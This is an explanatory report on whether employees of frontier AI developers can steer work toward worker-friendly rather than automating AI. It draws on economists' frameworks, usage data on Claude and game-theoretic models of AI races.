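# Competition between AI developers and the power of their staff to steer work toward worker-friendly AI

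## What worker-friendly AI is, and why staff may be unable to deliver it

Worker-friendly artificial intelligence (AI) makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This definition comes from *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who use the term "pro-worker AI". They contrast it with automation, in which a machine does a task that a person used to do. They say both can use the same underlying technology, but differ in what people build with it and how they use it.

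Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a large part in that choice. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI describes its approach as helping people pursue their own goals and "increasing their capabilities", and many of the people who build these systems say they want something similar. But the developers are also competing to build systems that can do most paid work unaided, which may leave well-meaning staff little room for steering. Steering here means changing the kinds of AI that developers build or the way people use them, not how fast AI advances.

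### What gives expertise its price

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish skills, which are broad capabilities such as analytical reasoning or dexterity, from expertise, which is the specific know-how required for a task such as welding or translating. Expertise commands a good wage only when it is scarce and some economically valuable activity requires it.

The paper illustrates scarcity by comparing school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both do the important job of keeping traffic from hitting people. In the United States, a crossing guard typically earns around $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school short of guards could train parents, teachers or even air traffic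 controllers, but an airport short of controllers could not fill its tower with crossing guards.

The definition of worker-friendly AI is hard to meet because pay depends on how scarce a worker's skills are, as well as on how much the worker produces. A tool can make a worker much faster and still lower that worker's pay if it also lets people without training do the job.

### Five kinds of technological change

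Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five categories by their effect on the value of expertise and on labour's share of income, which is the share of economic output that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
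| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
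| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |

All five kinds of technology typically raise productivity, so a productivity gain doesn't show which kind is in use. Johnson told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that AI is pro-worker when it increases demand for human expertise and employers pay people more as a result.

Whether the cable stripper raises an electrician's pay depends on prices. An electrician's hourly takings are the price per metre of cable multiplied by the metres installed per hour. With invented numbers, suppose a better tool lifts output from 10 metres an hour to 15. If the price stays near its old level of $6 a metre, hourly takings rise from $60 to about $90. If competition pushes the price down to $3, they fall to $45. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better or faster while the person stays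 necessary. On this framework, augmentation alone does not guarantee higher pay, although people in the AI industry often use the word as though it did.

Automating a task lowers the value of expertise in it because employers need fewer people to do it and the know-how becomes a cheap commodity. Hollywood screenwriters readily adopted word processors because studios didn't pay them to type. They resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the craft of storytelling. Acemoglu and colleagues still consider automation often useful to society, since it lowers prices and can raise wages for those who keep their jobs. But they also associate it with a decline in labour's share of value added, which fell in American manufacturing from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016.

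Expertise-levelling technology helps some workers and can hurt others. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can take a reading that once required someone to draw blood, a laboratory to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. The technician becomes more valuable, but the people who used to do those steps lose some of their scarcity unless they can move on to harder cases.

Only the creation of new tasks escapes this trade-off. Ethernet and fibre optics made wiring buildings more complicated, and someone had to learn to plan, install and maintain the wiring. Nobody already had that expertise, so no existing workers lost out as it spread. The same thing happened with data science. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. The long-run effect is large. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that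 more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

They call this category "unambiguously pro-worker" and say that it creates only winners, but their own history of work qualifies that claim. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and some of the occupations were arguably new. But the expertise was easy to acquire and the pay was low, so the economists treat these jobs as closer to "more work" than to "new work". Until about 1980, new work appeared across the whole range of occupations. After that, much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation was displacing factory and clerical workers who mostly lacked the education to move into them. New tasks can therefore raise the value of labour as a whole while doing little for displaced workers.

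### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance to show how similar-looking products can fall into different categories. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Certification requires vocational training or supervised experience, followed by federal exams.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is designed to make the work so simple that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. An uncertified worker wears a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors, and follows the system's step-by-step directions. The worker supplies eyes and hands until robots become dexterous enough to take over. An airline with this tool has no reason to keep paying for certified expertise, so mechanics' pay falls. The economists think it would fall even if airlines hired more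 technicians in response to the higher productivity.

An aircraft technician who uses the AMT Assistant (named for the technician's job title) still needs training and experience. The technician uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. The software asks follow-up questions, recommends tests and procedures, advises on regulations and fills in the paperwork. It also generates realistic practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. The technician can use it to take on rare faults and complicated troubleshooting that were out of reach before.

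The two tools differ in what a person must know to use them. The Automator makes a mechanic's knowledge unnecessary, while the Assistant extends that knowledge and is of little use to someone without it. However, Acemoglu and colleagues call the Assistant "a mixed bag for workers" because it also lets novices do jobs that airlines used to reserve for veterans, which makes it partly an expertise-levelling technology.

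They reserve the unqualified label for AMT Liftoff, a training and support tool that helps aircraft technicians move into spacecraft maintenance. Demand in that field is growing and almost nobody works in it yet, so the newcomers undercut no one. The economists acknowledge that they are assuming this, and they expect such tools to be fairly rare. Most real worker-friendly products will probably look more like the Assistant, with gains for many workers and some losses for the most experienced.

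The Automator would also help some people, because it would open the trade to those who now do lower-paid work. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving, since drivers with a phone no longer needed hard-won knowledge of the streets. By the economists' count, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to about 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu and colleagues do not class ride-hailing as pro-worker, because it made the drivers' expertise less valuable, but they acknowledge the new jobs and the benefit to passengers.

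### What frontier developers are trying to build

Researchers and engineers at a frontier developer gather training data, design practice tasks for the model, run training on large clusters of chips, and score the results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Other staff turn the models into products, probe them for dangerous behaviour, or study their effects on society. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic states in its prospectus for investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

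Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what a system can do, so a company could in principle build AGI and then sell it only as an assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless hold that AGI does not fit their definition of pro-worker technology, because its ultimate aim is to replace most of what workers do. This follows from their two conditions for valuable expertise, since a person's know-how is no longer scarce once a machine does the job better and costs less.

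The charter dates from 2018, and the company's language has shifted since. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity without repeating the definition. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the newer text as more political and more concerned with the present. Altman, the chief executive, promises "empowerment" for users and "universal prosperity", and suggests that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can take part in the value AI creates. That is a commitment to share the gains, which differs from keeping human expertise valuable because a person could receive a generous share of what AI produces while having no skill that anyone will pay for.

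### The squeeze argument

Acemoglu and colleagues look mainly to governments for a remedy. They list nine directions for policy, among them tax reform, antitrust enforcement and public spending on AI for health care and education, and none of the nine depends on what employees of AI developers do. In its summary of their work, The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), the policy programme that published it, states that individual firms do not bear the responsibility for making an AI-intensive future work well for workers. Someone who works at a frontier developer and wants to build the Assistant instead of the Automator may still hope to make a difference from the inside. The squeeze argument gives a reason to doubt it. It has four premises:

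1. A developer that falls behind loses money, staff and influence, so it must spend mainly on staying at the frontier.
2. AI that does work unaided pays better than AI that raises the value of workers.
3. Staff with other aims do not control computing power, budgets or publication, so their projects survive only where they cost the race little.
4. If these staff refuse to do the work or leave, others do it.

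The conclusion is that the goodwill of staff changes the direction of AI little.

The premise about falling behind treats AI development as a race in which being first or close to first brings a large share of the reward. Influence belongs on the list of losses because developers with public-spirited aims have given it as a reason to compete. In its charter, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, but also worries that the last stage of development could become a race with too little time for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, presents a commercial version of the premise. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

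Worker-friendly products may well be profitable. The argument requires only that automation be more profitable, or that developers and their customers expect it to be. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that leading firms do expect this, partly because of misaligned incentives and partly because the field is attached to AGI.

The third premise is about who decides. Imagine a small team at a frontier developer that wants to build a real version of the Assistant. It needs time on the company's chips, engineers, and permission to release what it makes. Managers may agree if the project costs little and earns some goodwill. If it would delay the next flagship model, they refuse, and the team has no chips of its own. Such a team may also have little formal power over the company. Under the share structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the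 co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, while a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Other employees receive a special class of share that votes only on limited matters, though Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The last premise concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused or left. Frontier developers do not seem short of applicants. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley's AI world, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that talent is flowing into a few labs partly because people in the field believe that anyone without equity in frontier AI will have no economic leverage in the future. If that is right, developers can quickly replace staff who leave, perhaps with people who have fewer scruples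 about automation.

The argument depends on worker-friendly AI being less profitable than automation and on competition being fierce. If worker-friendly AI were as profitable, a developer under fierce competition would have a commercial reason to build it even without pressure from staff. If competition were weak, a developer could afford to do less profitable work, and employees might persuade it to. Staff who stay have limited power because they don't control resources, and those who leave have limited power because they can be replaced. The argument doesn't require bad faith. Every engineer and manager could prefer the Assistant to the Automator, and each company could still build the Automator for fear that a rival would do so first.

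The conclusion is also one of degree. On this view, worker-friendly projects can exist and even succeed inside frontier developers as long as they stay cheap, but staff cannot shift most of a company's computing power and research toward such projects while its rivals press ahead.

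## Whether the design of an AI system decides its effect on workers

The squeeze argument assumes that developers could change AI's effect on workers by building it differently. If that effect depends mainly on how employers use a model, and little on how its developer trains, packages and sells it, then even employees with full control of a frontier developer could do little for workers by changing the design.

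### What a developer can set

A developer makes at least five kinds of choice that could matter to workers, though customers or rivals can weaken the effect of each.

| What the developer sets | What it could do for workers | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Reward a model for improving a skilled person's decisions as well as for finishing tasks alone | A model that advises well may also do the job well |
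| Interface defaults | Make the software ask for a person's judgement before it acts | Businesses that build the model into their own software can drop that step |
| Products sold | Offer aids for trained workers, such as the imagined AMT Assistant | A rival can sell the Automator |
| Prices | Charge for each employee who uses the tool, so the developer earns more when customers keep staff | Customers can switch to a seller that charges by the task |
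| Limits on customers' use | Forbid uses such as constant surveillance of staff | The developer may not see the use, and it has no say over whom a customer hires |

Some evidence suggests that products and defaults change how people work. Anthropic (2026) compared use of its model Claude in ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks, with use in Claude Code, a programming product in which Claude works as an agent, carrying out a sequence of actions toward a goal with little or no human prompting. A classifier rated how much each session left to Claude's discretion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the gap arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session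 had a single human prompt.

Claude Code runs on the most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people choose which product to open, and someone may open Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole article. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of design with users' intentions.

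A developer can also choose what kind of business to be in. Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, builds tools that let organisations fine-tune models (train them further) on their own knowledge. The company argues in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* that human knowledge and machine intelligence improve each other. Such tools could keep experts valuable, because someone has to teach and correct the model. They could also capture what the experts know and leave their employer with less reason to pay them. To address that danger, Acemoglu and colleagues include legal protection for workers' expertise among their nine policy directions.

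### Tools that assist one worker and replace another

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known promise to design AI for workers when he posted on X on 1 May 2026 that the company wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the industry, quotes the post in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026). According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, Altman added that "jobs doomerism" is probably wrong in the long term because people will find new and more fulfilling work. Later that month he again called a general collapse of employment unlikely, but conceded that some kinds of work, including customer support, will largely disappear, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.

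OpenAI has since set out plans both to automate research and to keep people in control. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The same document lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. OpenAI expects that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research, in tandem with its own researchers. People would set direction, make trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither this statement nor Altman's earlier promise of shared prosperity commits the company to keeping human expertise valuable.

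In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economist Noah Smith suspects that public relations explains part of the change in tone. He points to the industry's falling popularity and suggests that OpenAI may want to look friendlier than Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned loudly of job losses. Smith also notes that Altman has said for several years that people will find new things to do, so the message is not entirely new.

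Jasmine Sun's reply to Altman, also from May 2026, applies even if the promise is sincere. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, published on jasmi.news, Sun calls the plan to build "tool AI" instead of job-replacing AI "basically cope" and gives two hypothetical cases to support this.

In the first example, a senior designer at a design firm works with its leaders to create a brand guide, which sets the firm's colours, fonts and logos. A junior designer follows the guide to illustrate posts on the company blog. An image generator lets the senior designer mock up many more early ideas for colleagues to discuss. It also lets the editorial team produce the blog illustrations by typing a request, so the firm no longer needs the junior designer.

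The second case compares two software companies that buy Claude Code. One is a start-up that has planned far more features than its engineers can build. The engineers become more productive, and the company keeps hiring because they still can't keep up with the work. The other is an older firm that was already considering layoffs after three years of declining growth. It lays off half its engineers and tells the rest to make up the difference with AI.

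A developer could in principle favour one of the two designers because they do different tasks. For instance, it could build software for exploring ideas and leave out finished illustrations. But the engineers may do identical tasks with an identical product. Their outcomes differ because one employer faces growing demand and the other doesn't, and no setting in Claude Code changes that. Sun concludes that the difference between augmentation and automation is real but comes from "the firm/social context". Sun also doubts that OpenAI can or will restrict its customers to uses that assist workers.

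Some early evidence fits the designers' case. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents expanded. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. The number of junior hires could still have risen if the company hired more people overall, and the timing alone doesn't prove that agents caused the shift. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The people who lose out may therefore be applicants whom firms never hire. Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and neither set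 of workplaces represents the whole economy.

Seniority may not protect people for long either. In Sun's view, Claude Code in May 2026 was better than junior engineers but not senior ones, which raised demand for senior engineers. Sun thought firms might not need senior engineers in two years if coding agents kept improving at the same rate.

### Why agents may displace tools

Sun also draws on an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that systems which act will outcompete systems which only assist. A tool gives an answer or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes the action itself. As Sun summarises and extends the argument, it runs as follows:

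1. Keeping a person in the loop costs money, so a business can usually save by letting an agent finish the job.
2. Agents also become more capable than equivalent tools, because they can gather fresh data and learn from the results of what they do.
3. Developers are under heavy financial pressure to sell more capable and useful systems, so they build agents whatever they call their products.
4. Even if existing firms keep people beside the AI, new firms will organise themselves around agents and employ few people. As these firms gain customers, labour's share of income falls.

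Sun illustrates the second step with taxis. A driver using Google Maps is a person with a tool, while a self-driving Waymo car is a narrow agent. Sun expects the car to eventually drive better than the person with the map. For the fourth step, Sun's examples are start-ups in San Francisco and one-person companies in China.

This would undermine Altman's promise more than the two cases do. In those cases, a well-designed tool could at least survive in the market while helping some people and hurting others. If agents are both cheaper and better, a developer that sells only tools loses customers, and the workers who depended on its tools face competition from firms that use agents.

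The first step holds only when an agent makes few enough costly mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a system that automates work must be nearly flawless almost all the time, whereas a tool that assists an expert can be useful despite many imperfections because the expert can catch them. A stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose better, even though it can't make a diagnosis by itself. When an AI system was put in charge of a vending machine, customers persuaded it to give away PlayStations and stock live fish. The economists therefore expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs.

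Evidence from Anthropic's own workplace supports parts of both positions. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Human review therefore takes a lot of paid staff time, as the first step of the agent argument requires. But employees had also taken on new work, building tools to monitor the agents and keep track of their output. This work may raise the value of judgement for as long as the agents need watching. More reliable agents would weaken the economists' objection, because an employer would lose less by removing the person who checks their work.

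The pace will differ between occupations. Sun thinks that most jobs are much harder to automate than software and that AI is still far from full automation. The agent argument is therefore strongest where software can carry out the whole task and measure the result, and weaker where the job requires physical skill or a customer's trust.

### When the intention behind a tool matters

Some tools are hard to use against the people they help. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one on a Chinese delivery platform, where couriers have to call customers to get into locked buildings or find the right door. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot that turns the customer's speech into text and the courier's text into speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired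 couriers then outperformed the others, in line with the longer hours and greater experience many of them had. The chatbot removed an obstacle to using the expertise couriers were paid for, without replacing any of it.

With most tools, the effect on workers depends more on the employer. The economists also discuss Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that a start-up developed with a Pacific Northwest social enterprise employing people with disabilities. It currently helps cleaners. A language model reads their work orders and gives each person prompts suited to the job, repeating them when necessary. A cleaner facing a stubborn grease stain can get a video and advice on which product and technique to use. The system then uses a camera to check whether the work meets the contract, and directs the cleaner back to anything unfinished.

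Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers through an app called Amazon Flex. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that its technology differs little from that of Empowerment Companion, yet they class only the Companion as potentially pro-worker. They say the difference is "intention rather than technology". The Companion's makers want to support workers' autonomy and confidence, whereas Flex appears to serve central monitoring and control.

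Design matters somewhat in this contrast, because developers can build their intentions into features. The Companion's makers could show the results of the camera check only to the cleaner, or let the cleaner overrule them. They could also send every result to a manager and tie it to dismissal. But an employer that buys or commissions the software can ask for the second arrangement. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which model works better, for whom, or which will prevail in the long run. Employers might find the Companion more profitable if they used it like Flex.

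A frontier developer has even less control than the makers of such an app. It may supply only the language model, while another company writes the software and a third employs the cleaners. The developer's good intentions would benefit the cleaners only if both of those companies shared them or accepted conditions that preserved them.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index can show

Since 2025 Anthropic has published a series called the Anthropic Economic Index, with data on how people use Claude. The method relies on Claude. For a sample from November 2025, Anthropic asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave it and whether they were using it for work, study or personal reasons.

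The index sorts conversations into two broad modes, automation and augmentation. In automation, the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes "directive" requests, such as to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as when the user asks for an email and then for a more casual version. In augmentation, the user develops something together with Claude, asks it to explain a concept, or seeks feedback on their own work.

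The balance between augmentation and automation has moved back and forth. In the first study, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations to occupational tasks in O*NET, a United States government database of jobs. They classed 57 percent as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. The Decoder reported that by August 2025 automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. In the November 2025 sample, augmentation was ahead again, by 52 percent to 45, and the share of directive conversations had dropped from 39 percent to 32. These shares describe conversations with Claude, and automation is more common when businesses connect Claude to their own software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

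Anthropic's June 2026 report gives no new overall split. According to the report, sessions increasingly consist of long agent tasks, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude. The 52 percent figure predates much of this shift, so it is a poor guide to usage at the end of 2026.

Even a current figure would be weak evidence about jobs, because the index classifies conversations, not employers' staffing decisions. In Sun's design firm, the senior designer's session would probably count as augmentation and the editors' request for an illustration as automation, but neither record would show that the junior designer had lost a job. Automation can also make a worker more valuable, as when an accountant has Claude do a tedious reconciliation and spends the afternoon advising clients. The shares give a two-minute question the same weight as an agent's day of programming,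 and they don't measure wages.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey that linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their recent Claude sessions. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected it to take over more of their tasks, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Overall, 57 percent of respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated more were more likely to say so. If these impressions are right, workers can automate many of their tasks and still benefit.

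But the respondents already find Claude useful. About 30 percent work in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and another 23 percent are managers. Anthropic excluded infrequent users, and people who lost work because an employer adopted Claude had no particular reason to be in the sample. Respondents were also less hopeful about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60 percent.

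### How much room for steering remains

Design has the most influence when a product depends on expertise that the customer must still hire people to provide, as the AMT Assistant would, or removes an obstacle without taking over the paid work, as the couriers' chatbot did. It has the least influence when the product is a general-purpose model that one customer can use to assist workers and another to replace them. Frontier developers specialise in such models, so their staff would have to steer mainly through particular products, default settings and the choice of which abilities to train first.

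The last of these may offer more room for influence than Sun's argument suggests, since it comes before any customer has decided how to use the model. Smith doubts that society can dictate the economic value of a technology that doesn't exist yet, but thinks that researchers who see AI as a tool for people might focus on giving people new abilities, and that this could gradually change the direction of their work. No experiment has tested that idea, and an employer could still use the resulting model to cut staff. Whether employees of a frontier developer can steer their research this way depends on how much money, computing power and time their employer will give to projects that may bring in less than an agent would.

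## How a race limits what a developer can afford

A developer with a comfortable lead can use chips and engineers' time for something other than keeping that lead, but one that is level with its rivals may fall behind if it does the same. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this pressure, which is the first premise of the squeeze argument. The models mostly treat safety as what a developer gives up for speed, so applying them to workers takes an extra step.

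### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

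A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if a rival's AI works. Enmity is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability. The lead is the difference between their capabilities. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up can overtake it by cutting precautions. Suppose the leader picks safety level s.

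1. To win, the runner-up has to make up the lead, so its own safety must fall below s − lead. Winning is therefore worth slightly less than s − lead.
2. If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up can expect s × (1 − enmity).
3. Undercutting pays when s − lead is larger than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s × enmity > lead.
4. The leader stays just safe enough to make undercutting pointless:

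safety = min(1, lead / enmity)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise the safety level to 0.4, and the risk drops to 60 percent. Everyone on the leading team may want complete safety in both cases, but how much safety they can choose and still stay ahead depends on how close the runner-up is and how badly it wants to win.

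Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a disaster risk of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, which falls to one half when two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Public benchmarks put frontier developers closer to the informed case, although a released model's score reveals little about what a rival is still training.

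### When the loss falls on outsiders

In this model, a disaster also hurts the team that causes it, so even a reckless runner-up has some reason to be careful. But if a developer sells the Automator instead of the Assistant, aircraft mechanics lose wages while the developer keeps the revenue. Economists call a loss borne by outsiders an externality.

As an illustration, this report adapts the model by replacing safety with worker-friendliness, which lowers a team's score just as safety did but does not affect whether the AI works or how much the winner earns. Winning is now worth 1 to the runner-up, however little its AI does for workers. As long as the runner-up minds losing at all, it will drop worker-friendliness to zero if that is enough to win. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own worker-friendliness no higher than its lead.

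| Enmity (lead of 0.2) | Safety the leader can afford | Worker-friendliness the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

At full enmity the two columns match, because a runner-up that gets nothing from losing will accept any risk to win. As enmity falls, the leader can make its AI safer without losing the race, but not more worker-friendly. Even if rivals trust each other enough to make AI completely safe, competition could still keep them from doing anything for workers.

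The two kinds of harm are harder to separate in practice. Mass layoffs could drive away a developer's customers or bring regulation, and Smith's remarks about the industry's falling popularity suggest that some executives already worry about this. Unsafe AI can also injure many people who have no stake in any developer. In either case, a developer has a selfish reason to hold back only to the extent that the harm also affects the developer. It probably bears only a small share of the harm from lost wages, and may not feel it until years after the sale.

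### A contest for a prize

Companies usually divide a budget between racing and helping workers. A simple model of a contest shows how the size of the prize affects the split. The model is again an illustration made for this text, not an estimate of any real company's behaviour.

Each of *n* developers has one unit of resources to divide between racing and worker-friendly projects. A developer values each unit it spends on worker-friendly projects at *a*, which covers the income they bring and any goodwill its managers feel. The developers also compete for a prize *V*, and each receives a share equal to its share of all racing effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

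A little more racing raises a developer's prize income by V × (rivals' effort) / (total effort)² per unit, and costs it a. The developer keeps shifting resources into racing until the two are equal. If all n developers are alike and each races with effort x, rivals' effort is (n − 1)x and total effort is nx, so

x = (n − 1)V / (n²a), up to a maximum of 1.

| Developers | Prize V (with a = 1) | Each developer's racing share | Left for workers |
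|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 4 | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 5 | 4 | 64% | 36% |

With two developers, raising the prize from 2 to 4 is enough to eliminate the worker-friendly projects. Neither developer gains from the extra racing, because each still gets half the prize, as it would if both had put only a tenth of their resources into racing. But a developer that cut back alone would lose part of the prize to the other.

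A developer in this contest can still act on goodwill to some extent. Suppose the prize is 2 and one of the two developers comes to value worker-friendly projects twice as much, so that its a rises to 2. It cuts its racing share from 50 to 22 percent. Its rival, now facing a weaker opponent, cuts its own slightly, from 50 to 44 percent. Total spending on worker-friendly projects rises by a third. The more generous developer's share of the prize falls from a half to a third. If the prize pays for next year's chips, that developer starts the next round with less to spend.

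With a prize of 8, both developers already put everything into racing, and the same doubling of a for one of them still doesn't make it worthwhile to hold anything back. So the squeeze argument holds only if the prize is large compared with what worker-friendly work is worth to the developer, including the people in charge.

### Whether shared danger slows a race

Three economic models from 2026 cover races in which a disaster would hurt every competitor. They help show how much of a competitor's restraint comes from fear of being harmed itself. A developer would not have that fear about other people's wages.

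*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can also make the race safer, because they put some of the extra into safety.

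In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two rival firms, each advancing its technology at a steady pace, would choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. At any moment, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the chance of one grows as the leader's technology advances.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would not be worth the danger even against a rival that stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. Rivalry still raises this limit. With one set of illustrative values from Fudenberg and Koh, the limit is a technology level of about 1.0 if the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and about 3.5 if the more advanced firm takes a larger share.

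The limit depends on quick detection and on trust. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger keeps growing. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh open with an example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

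In this model, a firm stops only because it fears losing its own profits. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, such as workers elsewhere, the firm's profits keep rising with its technology and it never has a reason to stop, however well it can observe its rival. The model covers the pace of AI, not its direction, but the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to give up profitable automation.

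*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of these forces. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same research effort for all three, at the level that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent.

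The gap comes from what each developer counts when deciding whether to wait another month. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.0025. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, mostly because it might lose the commercial prize by waiting. The rest of the difference arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since its two rivals bear the rest. By the same logic, a developer counts none of the wages that workers lose.

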